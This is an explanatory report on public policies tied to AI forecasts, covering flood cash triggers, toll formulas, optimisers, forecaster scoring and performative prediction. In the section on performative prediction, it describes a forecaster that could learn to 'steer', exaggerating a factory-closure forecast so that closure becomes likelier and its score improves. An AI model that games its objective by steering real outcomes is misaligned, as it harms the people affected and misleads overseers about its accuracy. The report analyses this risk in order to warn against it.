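# Policies that adjust automatically to AI forecasts, and the risks of letting optimisers allocate public resources

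## How a policy can follow a forecast automatically

A forecast-driven policy is a public policy that adjusts, by a rule fixed in advance, when a forecast changes. For example, when weather forecasts met conditions agreed beforehand, the United Nations World Food Programme (WFP) sent 5,000 taka (about $40) by mobile money to households at high risk of flooding in Bandarban, a hill district of Bangladesh. WFP sent the cash before the flood's expected peak, without waiting for a damage survey.

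Every system of this kind has six parts: data, a forecast, a rule, an instrument, an effect on the world, and new data. WFP's *Anticipatory Action Activation* (2026) describes all six for a similar payment in the country's north-east. The data were rainfall and river levels. The forecast, made in late April 2026, was that the river would be more than a metre above its monsoon danger level on 30 April. The rule was a trigger, meaning a forecast level at which a payment or rule takes effect. WFP had tied it to river levels that did severe damage in the past. The instrument, meaning the thing a policy sets, was a cash transfer to more than 20,000 households. The effect was whatever those households protected with the money. The new data were further river readings, and WFP's teams kept monitoring two more districts in case the water reached the triggers there too.

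A forecast-driven policy is automatic in the sense that the link between forecast and action is fixed, whether a person or a computer carries out the action. In the flood example, people read the bulletins, and WFP and a partner firm checked the river levels against rainfall forecasts to reduce the risk of a false alarm. But the plan already specified whether a flood of that size warranted a payment.

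### Four degrees of delegation

A government can let a forecast determine more or less of a decision. In the mildest arrangement, officials use the forecast only as advice. In Alberta, an AI system estimates the likelihood of wildfires across the province's protected forests, and the authorities use its estimates when they position crews and equipment ahead of a fire. Budgets could work the same way. RAND's *Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025), a commentary on state and local government in the United States, describes a hypothetical AI system that forecasts climate risk, population and housing development and then gives policymakers non-binding suggestions for moving money between housing vouchers, transit and air-quality programmes.

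In a more automatic policy, a forecast triggers a fixed action, as in Bangladesh. GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) describes a version that uses AI forecasts. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, worked in 53 communities in Kogi state in 2024. It had hydrologists turn river forecasts from Google's FloodHub system into maps of the land likely to flood. Each enrolled person was due $105 once more than 20% of their community's area was forecast to flood.

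A trigger has two states, on and off. A formula moves the instrument continuously. Suppose a city wants no more than 1,800 cars an hour on a bridge and sets its toll, in dollars, as follows:

toll = 4 + 0.002 × (forecast cars per hour − 1,800)

A forecast of 2,300 cars puts the toll at $5, and a forecast of 1,300 puts it at $3. The number 0.002 is the gain, which is how far the instrument moves for a given gap between forecast and target. Doubling the gain would raise the toll for a forecast of 2,300 cars to $6. A budget can also follow a formula, such as one that adds a set sum to a district's school funding for each extra pupil forecast.

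A government delegates most fully when it uses an optimiser, a system that searches for the allocation that scores highest on a stated measure, called the objective. *The Agentic State* (2025), a white paper on AI agents in government, proposes that legislators set broad goals while agents adjust the specific rules and thresholds "with limited or no human intervention". In one example, a city instructs its agent to bring particulate pollution below the level that endangers health, at the lowest total financial cost. The paper leaves open how a government would test such a system or reverse a change that went wrong.

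### Why an optimiser differs from a formula

The people who write a toll formula can work out the toll for every possible forecast before any driver pays it. A council can debate the $4 and the 0.002 in the formula, and a driver can check the bill. With an optimiser, officials set the objective and the limits, and the system searches the permitted allocations *a* for the one with the highest expected score *J(a)*. It needs a conditional forecast, which predicts the outcome if a particular action is taken, for each allocation it considers, including many that nobody has tried.

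The reason to use a search is that it may find a better plan than any official would have thought of. But it gives no weight to anything missing from the objective. If the city's agent counts only pollution and money, it ignores noise, jobs and which neighbourhood loses its bus route until somebody adds them to the objective.

Even the things that officials do write into a policy are usually proxies, meaning measurable quantities used in place of the outcome that matters. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* describes how Peru's welfare system turns household poverty into administrative data and classifications that support decisions about who is eligible for help. GiveDirectly's 20% threshold is also a proxy, and an imperfect one, for harm to families. Some better-off people in flooded wards received the money, while some poor people who had already moved to higher ground lost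 property and got nothing.

Under a fixed trigger, errors like these stay roughly as they were when the trigger was designed. An optimiser tends to make the proxy less reliable, because a search is good at finding easy ways to raise the score without improving the outcome. This tendency is known as Goodhart's law.

The bridge also shows a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes the data or conditions it later responds to. A forecast of heavy traffic raises the toll, so some drivers stay away and the next count of cars is lower. The forecast then falls, the toll drops, and the drivers come back. Flood payments are easier to manage because cash does not alter the height of a river, but they can still affect later records of damage. If families who receive early money lose less, the same water level will look less dangerous in those records, and someone who uses them to reset the trigger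 may set it too high.

### The case for rules and the case for discretion

Speed is the most visible benefit of a fixed rule. When a flood warning in Nepal met the trigger, the UN's emergency fund released $3.4 million within six minutes, according to ReliefWeb. In Bangladesh in July 2024, the same fund allocated $6.2 million within 16 minutes of the alerts, and the agencies and their partners reached about 430,000 people within five days, according to Alhassan. The five days are a better guide to what villagers experienced, since the minutes measure only how fast money left the fund. Both the release of money and the delivery of aid depended on people having agreed the plan and set the money aside long before.

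Automatic rules also have a less obvious benefit, which is commitment. A minister who pays out before a flood takes a political risk. The spending looks foolish if the flood never comes, and if the payment works, there is less damage to show it was needed. Well-connected districts will also press for money whether or not they are in danger. An official who decides case by case therefore has reasons to delay or give in. A rule adopted before a flood threatens removes most of that choice, and it lets households and aid agencies plan around a payment they can expect.

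Bangladesh uses this approach widely. AATWG's *Anticipatory Action Mechanism in 2026* (2026), from the national working group on early action, lists 24 active frameworks covering eight hazards, with about $37.5 million allocated in advance. Together, the frameworks aim to reach 6.2 million people, including those who would receive only a warning. A government can always repeal a rule or empty the fund behind it, so the strength of the commitment depends on how much political damage that would cause.

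One argument for automatic rules is that they are more consistent than officials. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* draws on research into "noise", the unwanted variation in human judgement caused by things like mood or the time of day. An algorithm removes this variation because it gives the same answer to the same inputs. The OECD adds that this does not remove every error, and warns that flaws in a system can be hard to spot and can spread when people defer to it. A flawed rule repeats the same mistake in every district at once, whereas the mistakes of inconsistent officials are scattered.

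Human discretion is useful when something happens that the people who wrote the rule did not foresee. In Kogi, residents who watched the water each day spotted early floods that, in GiveDirectly's view, the AI forecasts alone might have missed. Staff also used an override, a person's power to stop or change an automatic decision, to pause payments in two wards while they checked doubts about recipients' identities. The 3,250 people elsewhere had their money by 6 October, but the 1,400 people in those wards received theirs on 24 October, three days after the floods peaked. The check may well have been right, but the delay meant that those recipients missed the main benefit of the scheme.

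The other reason for discretion is that people disagree about values, which better forecasting does little to resolve. A model can estimate how many asthma attacks a cleaner bus fleet would prevent and how many families a voucher programme would house, but those estimates don't determine how many prevented attacks are worth as much as housing one family.

Such judgements can also be part of a score that looks purely technical. *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI* (Medaglia, 2025) describes the risk score that France's family allowance fund used to look for overpayments and fraud. Civil society groups challenged the score because its criteria assigned higher risk to people with disabilities and to single mothers. Even if the predictions were accurate, someone would have to decide whether a benefits office may treat people as higher risk on those grounds.

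The choice between rules and discretion is usually made separately for each part of a policy. Rules suit decisions that recur often, need a fast response and have an aim few people dispute. These conditions hold unusually well for river floods in Bangladesh but mostly not for a city's budget.

### What AI adds

Policies can be tied to forecasts without AI, but a shortage of forecasts has limited the practice. Predicting how a river will behave takes gauges, years of records and specialists, and few public questions have the equivalent of all three. AI systems can work with much messier material. The OECD notes that they can process unstructured data and detect weak signals of change. Its list of possible uses includes demand for public services, current economic output, fraud, and new developments in regulated industries. A system could track those developments continuously through market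 reports, news and social media.

A language model can also give a probability for almost any question put in plain words. An agency could ask every hour whether rents in a given district will rise by more than 5% before June, and pay little beyond the computing time. More detailed forecasts also become cheaper. GiveDirectly checked its forecasts daily and set triggers for areas up to ten times smaller than the local government areas that most such schemes use.

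This widens the range of instruments that a government could tie to a forecast. An agency can also now have a forecast long before anyone has a record of how accurate such forecasts are. An hourly forecast makes an hourly price possible, but some of the forecast's movement from hour to hour will be error, and a formula will pass that error on to the people who pay.

### How governments use AI now

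In most recorded government uses, AI advises officials. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* (2025) examined 200 cases across 11 functions of government. Better forecasting was an aim in 15% of them, and better decisions or a better understanding of the present in 18%. In Belgium, a system predicts slippery roads so that crews can spread de-icer in time. In Korea, dBrain+ analyses fiscal and economic data for officials who manage public finances. The OECD cautions that its sample does not represent all government AI.

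In the OECD's 2023 index, 70% of countries had used AI to improve internal processes, but only 33% had used it to improve the design or implementation of policy. The gap may have narrowed since then. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Digital Government Outlook 2026*, which summarises a later OECD report, lists the adoption of AI across policy domains among the largest advances since 2023. It also finds that governments are much better at writing digital strategies than at carrying them out.

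The United States publishes the most detailed count of government AI uses. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), the official inventory released in April 2026 lists 3,611 uses, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818. The inventory includes translation tools and chatbots, so its total is a poor measure of how much agencies delegate to AI. The number of "high-impact" uses is a closer measure, because agencies must apply that label when the AI's output is "the principal basis" for an outcome that matters to people's rights or safety. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 of these, about 12% of the inventory.

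Even that number only roughly indicates how many systems act automatically. The label covers systems that recognise or classify as well as those that forecast, and a person may still sign off on the result. Agencies also decide for themselves which uses get the label. Brookings found 32 uses that had the previous administration's equivalent label in 2024 but lost high-impact status by 2025, including nine law-enforcement systems at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

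Some entries do point towards greater delegation. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, describe a system under development at the Federal Bureau of Prisons that would predict misconduct by new inmates and help determine who goes into high-security confinement. The Department of Energy, they add, is testing AI control of nuclear reactors to respond autonomously to safety incidents. They complain that most entries are only about a sentence long, too short for a reader to tell how much a system decides. Agencies must publish more detail on high-impact uses, including testing before deployment, monitoring and routes of appeal. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems already deployed lacked some of the required information.

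## Judging whether an AI forecast is accurate enough to act on

Before an agency ties money to an AI forecast, it needs to know how accurate the forecaster is on the kind of question the policy depends on. Forecasting tournaments now give good evidence of accuracy on elections, company results and economic figures. No tournament covers next winter's demand for hostel beds in one city, so an agency that depends on that forecast also needs to run its own test.

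### How a language-model forecaster works

Most of these forecasters consist of a general language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and a program that directs it to research a question and estimate a probability. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes trying one from the company FutureSearch. He wanted to know whether a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold would succeed. Because "succeed" is too vague to score, he asked for the probability that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the program had read 16 websites and started three subagents, which are further copies of a model that each do part of the research. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it gave a probability of 7% and listed 212 sources. A competing system, Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster, someone with an outstanding forecasting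 record, gave 5–10%, depending on how an ambiguity in the question was interpreted.

The instructions behind such a forecast can be short. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for people and bots, publishes the prompt it gives its own bots. The prompt contains the question, the exact conditions for a yes, a summary of recent news and the date. Before giving a number, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. The prompt also includes a reminder to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

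Stronger systems do this several times and combine the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the system built by Cassi AI, one of the best in mid-2026. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for material on each, discards what is old or irrelevant, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final figure. A simpler method is to take the middle estimate. If five runs give 4%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 30%, the median is 7%, whereas the 30% raises the mean to about 11%.

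A specialised flood model predicts water levels from rainfall and river levels, using the same calculation every day. Models of weather or electricity demand also rely on steady streams of measurements. Their builders can test them on decades of old readings. That kind of test is harder to trust with a language model, which may have read about the old flood during training. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench, a continuously updated test of AI forecasting, avoids this problem by using only questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

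An agency will usually do better to start from a specialised model if one with a long track record exists. A language model might still add information to a flood forecast that river gauges miss, such as a news report of a breached embankment. Language models are most useful for questions that no specialised model covers, such as whether a large local employer will close its plant by March.

### Scoring a forecaster

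If a forecaster gives a flood a 7% chance and the flood comes, the forecaster may still be a good one, since floods should follow about seven in every hundred such forecasts. A fair judgement needs many forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

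Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Forecasts of quantities, such as cars per hour, need a different measure, for example the average error in cars per hour.

A forecaster is calibrated when events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply, so that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful, because one that gives every week the long-run average chance of a flood can be perfectly calibrated without telling dangerous weeks from safe ones. The Brier score improves with both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart, so strength in one can hide weakness in the other.

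Suppose two forecasters each cover the same 200 weeks, in which 19 floods occur:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Weeks | Floods in those weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 180 | 9 |
| A | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| B | 2% | 150 | 3 |
| B | 20% | 30 | 6 |
| B | 30% | 20 | 10 |

Forecasts A and B both have a Brier score of 0.068. B does well in the low-risk weeks, where it separates the safer weeks from the less safe ones. But B gave a 30% chance of flooding in each of the 20 most dangerous weeks, and floods came in ten of them. A policy that pays out when the forecast reaches 40% would never pay if it used B. If it used A, it would pay in all 20 of those weeks, and ten of the payments would come before a flood.

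An agency that noticed the fault could treat B's 30% as 50%, or lower the trigger. It would need a longer record to be sure, because even if B's 30% were accurate, ten or more floods would occur in 20 such weeks about one time in 20. If a formula adjusts a price continuously, miscalibration matters across the whole range of forecasts.

### How AI compares with skilled people

Metaculus runs the most careful comparison of human and AI forecasters, matching a team of ten professionals against a team of the ten best bots. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots answered 297 questions about events due by May, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It chose the bot team by results on the other questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through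 luck on the 99 used to compare the teams.

The scores below compare the bot team with the Pros since 2024. Zero means they performed equally, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Round | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

These scores are logarithmic, so −20 means the bots put roughly a fifth less probability on the correct answers than the Pros did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the latest figure, a lead for the Pros that was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). This doesn't prove that the teams are equal. In spring, for instance, the 95% confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Individually, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot in the summer round, down from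 nine in the spring.

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, supports the same conclusion, though its comparison is weaker. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) reported that the best model clearly trailed superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081, and projected parity for late 2026. By July 2026, slightly earlier than projected, the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) reports that by October superforecasters scored 68.9 on the benchmark's index and the best AI systems 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored just over 61. On this index, 100 means complete confidence and no mistakes, and answering 50% to every question scores 50,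 so the best human and AI forecasters are still much closer to guessing than to perfection.

Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, and the AI systems have been answering different questions since. The institute adjusts for difficulty but concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but some of its objections are sound. One superforecaster quoted in the firm's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* stressed that in April superforecasters led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on "market" questions, which come from prediction platforms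 and often concern one-off events, but by July Cassi's system ranked above them on those questions too.

ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price with each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August scored worse than they would have by copying that price. After allowing for the number of comparisons, Dominus found that none had demonstrably beaten it. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. A good score on market questions is therefore weak evidence of how well a forecaster would do on an agency's own question, which will rarely have a market price to copy.

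Alexander quotes a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue against worrying about near-term superintelligence, that AI would "not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams. They reasoned that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance in the events themselves, and that skilled people are already near the limit of how accurate these forecasts can be.

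As of December 2026 the prediction has held up, though by a smaller margin than many people would have guessed a year earlier. In 2025 de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He had changed his mind by August 2026, when bots held five of the top ten places in an unfinished Metaculus tournament open to everyone (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). He now works with Preseen, whose bots compete in these events. The best bots have only matched the Pro team, however, which is compatible with the prediction. Their score barely changed between spring and summer, as would be expected if there were a ceiling near human skill, but two rounds are too few to tell a ceiling from a pause. The rounds also test the prediction only loosely, because they mix geopolitics with business, science and sport. Alexander, who usually disagrees with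 Kapoor and Narayanan, expected that another year would give a good idea of who was right.

For a policy designer, the cost of a forecast may matter more than whether humans or AI forecast more accurately. A team of human superforecasters charges thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). Forecasts of similar quality for a few dollars make it practical to ask hundreds of local questions. If chance limits accuracy, a better model will not remove the false alarms, so the policy has to be able to withstand them.

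### Where a good average misleads

A forecaster can do well overall and badly on the questions that matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

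Forecasts of rare events are especially hard to check. Suppose a type of dam fails in one year out of a hundred. A forecaster who always gives 0% gets a Brier score of 0.0100, and one who always gives the correct 1% gets 0.0099. These scores are so close that the agency would have to wait decades for enough failures to tell which forecaster is better. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, suggests testing forecasters of catastrophe on related events that happen more often. This is sensible, but good calibration on small leaks is only indirect evidence of good calibration on collapses.

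Long horizons cause a similar difficulty. The questions in the spring Metaculus round resolved within about five months, while a school-building programme depends on births and migration over a decade or more. The agency would have replaced the model many times before it could check the first ten-year forecasts. This uncertainty also makes it easier to dismiss unwelcome forecasts. When FutureSearch and Preseen gave 1% and 2.2% for a US–China treaty to slow AI, an outcome Alexander's own movement was working towards, he decided that the question probably lay outside what such systems are good at. He may be right, but he admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject the forecasters the first time they contradicted his worldview.

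Some forecasting questions never resolve. In its answer about colds, FutureSearch warned that the United States doesn't routinely count them across the population, so even if colds did halve, it might be impossible to verify. Forecasts of what would follow from a policy nobody adopts have the same problem, which matters a good deal when forecasting outcomes that the policy itself will change.

Sudden changes in conditions may be the most serious of these weaknesses for a policy meant to respond to emergencies. Giving extra weight to the status quo improves forecasts in ordinary times but makes them worst when the usual pattern breaks. For example, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, despite their record on geopolitics, had underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts or company leaders had. According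 to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year, but AI did solve one. In a set of 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and subject experts alike had underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology.

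An agency might hope to guard against such errors by consulting several AI forecasters. How far this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose every forecaster's error has the same variance and any two errors have correlation ρ. Averaging *n* forecasters leaves this fraction of the variance:

ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*

Averaging ten forecasters cuts the error variance to 10% of a single forecaster's if their errors are independent, but only to 82% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Bots often have much in common. In the spring round, the winner, the best open-source bot and Metaculus's own top bot all got news from AskNews, so one misreported event could mislead all three. The developer of the open-source bot included Grok, a model from a different company, because its forecasts correlated less with the others. Adding forecasters indiscriminately does not help. In the summer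 round, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, while a team of the best ten scored −0.26. Because AI forecasts can share errors, the closeness of the two AI estimates about colds is weaker confirmation than it would be if the estimates were independent.

### An acceptance test

An agency can test a forecaster on the agency's own questions by shadow running, in which the system produces forecasts under working conditions but the policy ignores them. The agency first writes each question exactly as the live rule will use it, specifying the event, its minimum severity, the area, the deadline and the data that will decide the answer. It then fixes the model version, prompt and sources, and stores every forecast before the outcome is known. It should also count missing answers. De Neufville notes that AI forecasters cannot always read web pages that people can. A government's river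 bulletin could easily be one of those pages.

The trial has to last long enough to produce many forecasts near the trigger. If events follow 40% of such forecasts, 25 cases will estimate that rate only to within about 19 percentage points either way, and 100 cases to within about 10. In a small sample, one result can noticeably change the score. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) scored forecasts for 16 races while Alaska was still undecided, and the superforecasters' Brier score would be 0.086 or 0.108 depending on who won there. The cases should also be reasonably independent. Forecasts for ten districts on one river in the same week are closer to one test than to ten. Where the trigger is reached only once or twice a year, the agency may never collect enough cases. It would then be safer to rely on a specialised model with a long record,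 or to use the AI forecast only as advice.

The agency should next compare the forecasts with a simple baseline, such as the long-run average, last year's figure or the model already in use. In the flood example, forecasting the average rate of 9.5% every week would give a Brier score of 0.086. A and B both score 0.068, about a fifth better, so B would pass if this were the only test. The agency therefore also needs to test calibration near the trigger. It might require a score at least 10% better than the best baseline, and event rates within ten percentage points of the forecasts in the range where the policy acts. It should write down both thresholds before the trial starts, because officials who have already paid for a system will be tempted to accept whatever it achieves.

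The agency can use the same numbers in a rule for withdrawing the forecaster later. If the forecaster's Brier score over the past year is higher, and therefore worse, than the baseline's, or its calibration near the trigger drifts outside the permitted range, the policy goes back to the baseline until the agency has found the cause. The rule should allow for bad luck, because twelve separate monthly checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years. A longer window or a stricter threshold reduces that risk, but the agency would then take longer to notice a real failure.

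The forecaster should also return to shadow running when its model changes, even if the supplier calls the change an upgrade. Metaculus ran many models with the same prompt in spring 2026, and GPT-5.1 averaged 11.32 points against 8.62 for the newer GPT-5.2, both on their high reasoning settings. The margins of error overlap, so the newer model may be no worse, but an agency that switched automatically would have had no evidence that it was better. The agency can keep using the old version during the new trial if the supplier still offers it, so continued access is worth settling in the contract.

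## Forecasting outcomes that the policy itself will change

Once a forecaster has passed shadow running and the policy starts to act on its forecasts, the policy can change the outcomes, sometimes so that no forecast can be correct. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give an example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. A government orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents an outbreak that would otherwise be certain. Any forecast above 50% therefore leads to distancing and no outbreak, so the right figure would have been 0%. But any forecast of 50% or lower leads to no distancing and an outbreak, so the right figure would have been 100%.

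A prediction that changes the outcome it predicts is called a performative prediction, and the 90% forecast is a self-defeating one. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out that a disease forecast may look wrong in hindsight largely because people acted on it. If the predicted event didn't happen, the 90% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.81, far worse than that of a forecaster who always answers 50%. An agency that stopped using forecasters based on such scores could drop one whose warnings were working.

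Other forecasts are self-fulfilling. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two kinds of hospital model. One estimates a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies, as forecast. The other estimates the chance that a discharged patient will soon be back in hospital. A high estimate prompts follow-up care, which may keep the patient at home and so make the forecast look wrong. Judging the models by accuracy alone would therefore favour the first, even though its forecast contributed to a death.

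The easiest way to avoid the problem is to forecast something the policy cannot affect. WFP's river-level trigger does this, whereas a trigger based on forecast damage would be partly self-defeating. A short horizon can also help. Boeken and colleagues cite a Covid-19 project whose forecasts covered too short a period for new public health measures to have much effect. But for many policies, officials need to forecast the outcome the policy is meant to change, over a period long enough for the policy to work.

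### When a correct forecast exists

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because an authoritative published forecast would change the economy it described. Two replies appeared in 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and one by Herbert Simon on elections. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) sets out their argument. Let *f* be the forecast and *R(f)* the outcome after people respond to it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast is correct if *R(f)* = *f*.

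If *R* is continuous, with no jumps, at least one correct forecast must exist. At *f* = 0 the outcome cannot be below the forecast, and at *f* = 1 it cannot be above it. The difference *R(f)* − *f* therefore starts at zero or higher and ends at zero or lower. Without a jump, it must equal zero at some *f*, and that forecast is correct.

The epidemic example has no correct forecast because the outcome jumps when the forecast passes 50%. Suppose the government instead phased in its restrictions, from none at a forecast of 40% to full strength at 60%, and the chance of an outbreak fell evenly from 100% to 0% over that range. A forecast of 50% would bring half-strength restrictions and a 50% chance of an outbreak, so it would be correct. A trigger can create the same kind of jump as in the epidemic example whenever the action it sets off affects the forecast outcome.

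Continuity guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but there may be more than one. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank is safe, depositors leave their money in and the bank survives. If the forecaster announces that it will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Either forecast would be accurate, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the one that leads to the better outcome.

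### What happens when the model learns from its own effects

Machine learning usually assumes that a model's predictions do not affect the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, drop that assumption. In their framework, using a model with parameters θ produces a distribution of data D(θ). If ℓ(*Z*; θ) is the model's loss, or error, on a piece of data *Z*, its expected loss in use is its performative risk:

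PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], where *Z* is drawn from D(θ)

Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data used to judge them. The paper distinguishes two kinds of good model. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data gives back the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. Engineers usually deal with changing data by retraining, which is a search for a stable model.

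Suppose a city forecasts how many people will need a hostel bed each winter and spends money on preventing evictions in proportion to the forecast. Demand then follows this formula:

outcome = 80 − 0.5 × forecast

Without prevention, 80 people would need a hostel bed. For every two people added to the forecast, the city funds enough extra help to keep one person out of the hostels, a slope of −0.5. The city retrains its model every year, and the model forecasts that each winter's outcome will match the previous winter's. The table also shows a city with a more effective programme, where the slope is −1.2.

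| Winter | Forecast with slope −0.5 | Forecast with slope −1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 60.0 | 32.0 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 41.6 |
| 4 | 55.0 | 30.1 |
| 5 | 52.5 | 43.9 |
| 6 | 53.8 | 27.3 |

With a slope of −0.5, the forecast settles at 53.3, where it matches the outcome. With a slope of −1.2, a forecast of 36.4 would be correct, but retraining moves the forecast further from that value every winter. Last winter's figure becomes a worse guide as prevention becomes more effective. Tolls and other prices can oscillate for the same reason.

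Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for retraining to settle. It always converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift per unit change in the model. The strong convexity γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. The smoothness constant β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if that number is below 1. In the hostel example the loss is the squared error, for which γ and β both equal 2, and ε is the size of the slope. The condition is therefore met when the slope is smaller than 1 in size, which is true of 0.5 but not 1.2.

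The phased epidemic rule fails this test badly. Between forecasts of 40% and 60%, the chance of an outbreak falls five percentage points for each point added to the forecast. A forecast of 50% would be correct, but retraining from 51% would give 45%, then 75%. With the original trigger, the forecast would alternate between 0% and 100% for ever, as Perdomo and colleagues show with an almost identical example.

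A city can often reduce the swings by moving its forecast only part of the way to the latest outcome. If the second city moved halfway each time, its forecast would go from 40 to 36 and then to 36.4. It could also estimate the slope and solve for the correct forecast directly. The theorem is less useful to a city whose forecaster is a large neural network, because such a model's loss is generally not strongly convex in its parameters.

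### An accurate forecast can come with a bad outcome

When the first city's forecast settles at 53.3, its model has no error to correct, but 53 people still need a bed. If the city had spent as though 80 people would need one, only 40 would have. The forecast of 80 would have been badly wrong, but 13 more people would have kept their homes. Whether that is worth the extra money depends on the cost of prevention, which accuracy doesn't measure. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never contradict it.

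A search for the most accurate model can do active harm. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. To put the same mathematics in terms of a factory, suppose that a published forecast of closure frightens off suppliers:

chance of closure = 0.6 + 0.2 × forecast

A forecast of 75% is correct because it makes the chance of closure exactly 75%, and its expected Brier score is 0.188. A forecast of 83% exaggerates, since it raises the chance of closure only to about 77%, but its expected Brier score is 0.183, which is slightly better because lower scores are better. The score improves because closure is now closer to certain and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error by changing the outcome steering, as opposed to learning. A system trained to minimise the error of its forecasts once they are in use could learn to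 exaggerate without anyone intending it, and make the factory more likely to close.

Researchers agree that stable and optimal models can differ, but the size of the gap varies. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two lie within 2*L*ε/γ of each other, where *L* limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Retraining therefore gets close to the optimum when predictions have little effect on the data. This guarantee weakens as the effect grows, and Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal. Their methods look for the optimum directly. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* why this is usually much harder than finding a stable model. An agency can check stability with data from the model it is using, but to show that a model is optimal, it has to know how every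 alternative would have changed the data.

Even a model that is optimal in this sense only minimises forecast error. A city that wants fewer people in hostels would do better to choose its prevention budget by weighing the number of people who would end up in hostels against the cost of prevention, using the forecast as an input.

### Why a central bank cannot simply follow private forecasts

Economists studied a version of this problem long before governments had AI forecasts. A central bank that wants inflation of 2% could adjust interest rates until private forecasters expect 2%. *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) shows that such strict targeting is typically inconsistent with a rational-expectations equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, people know the policy rule and forecast as well as their information allows, and the policy and the economy are consistent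 with their forecasts.

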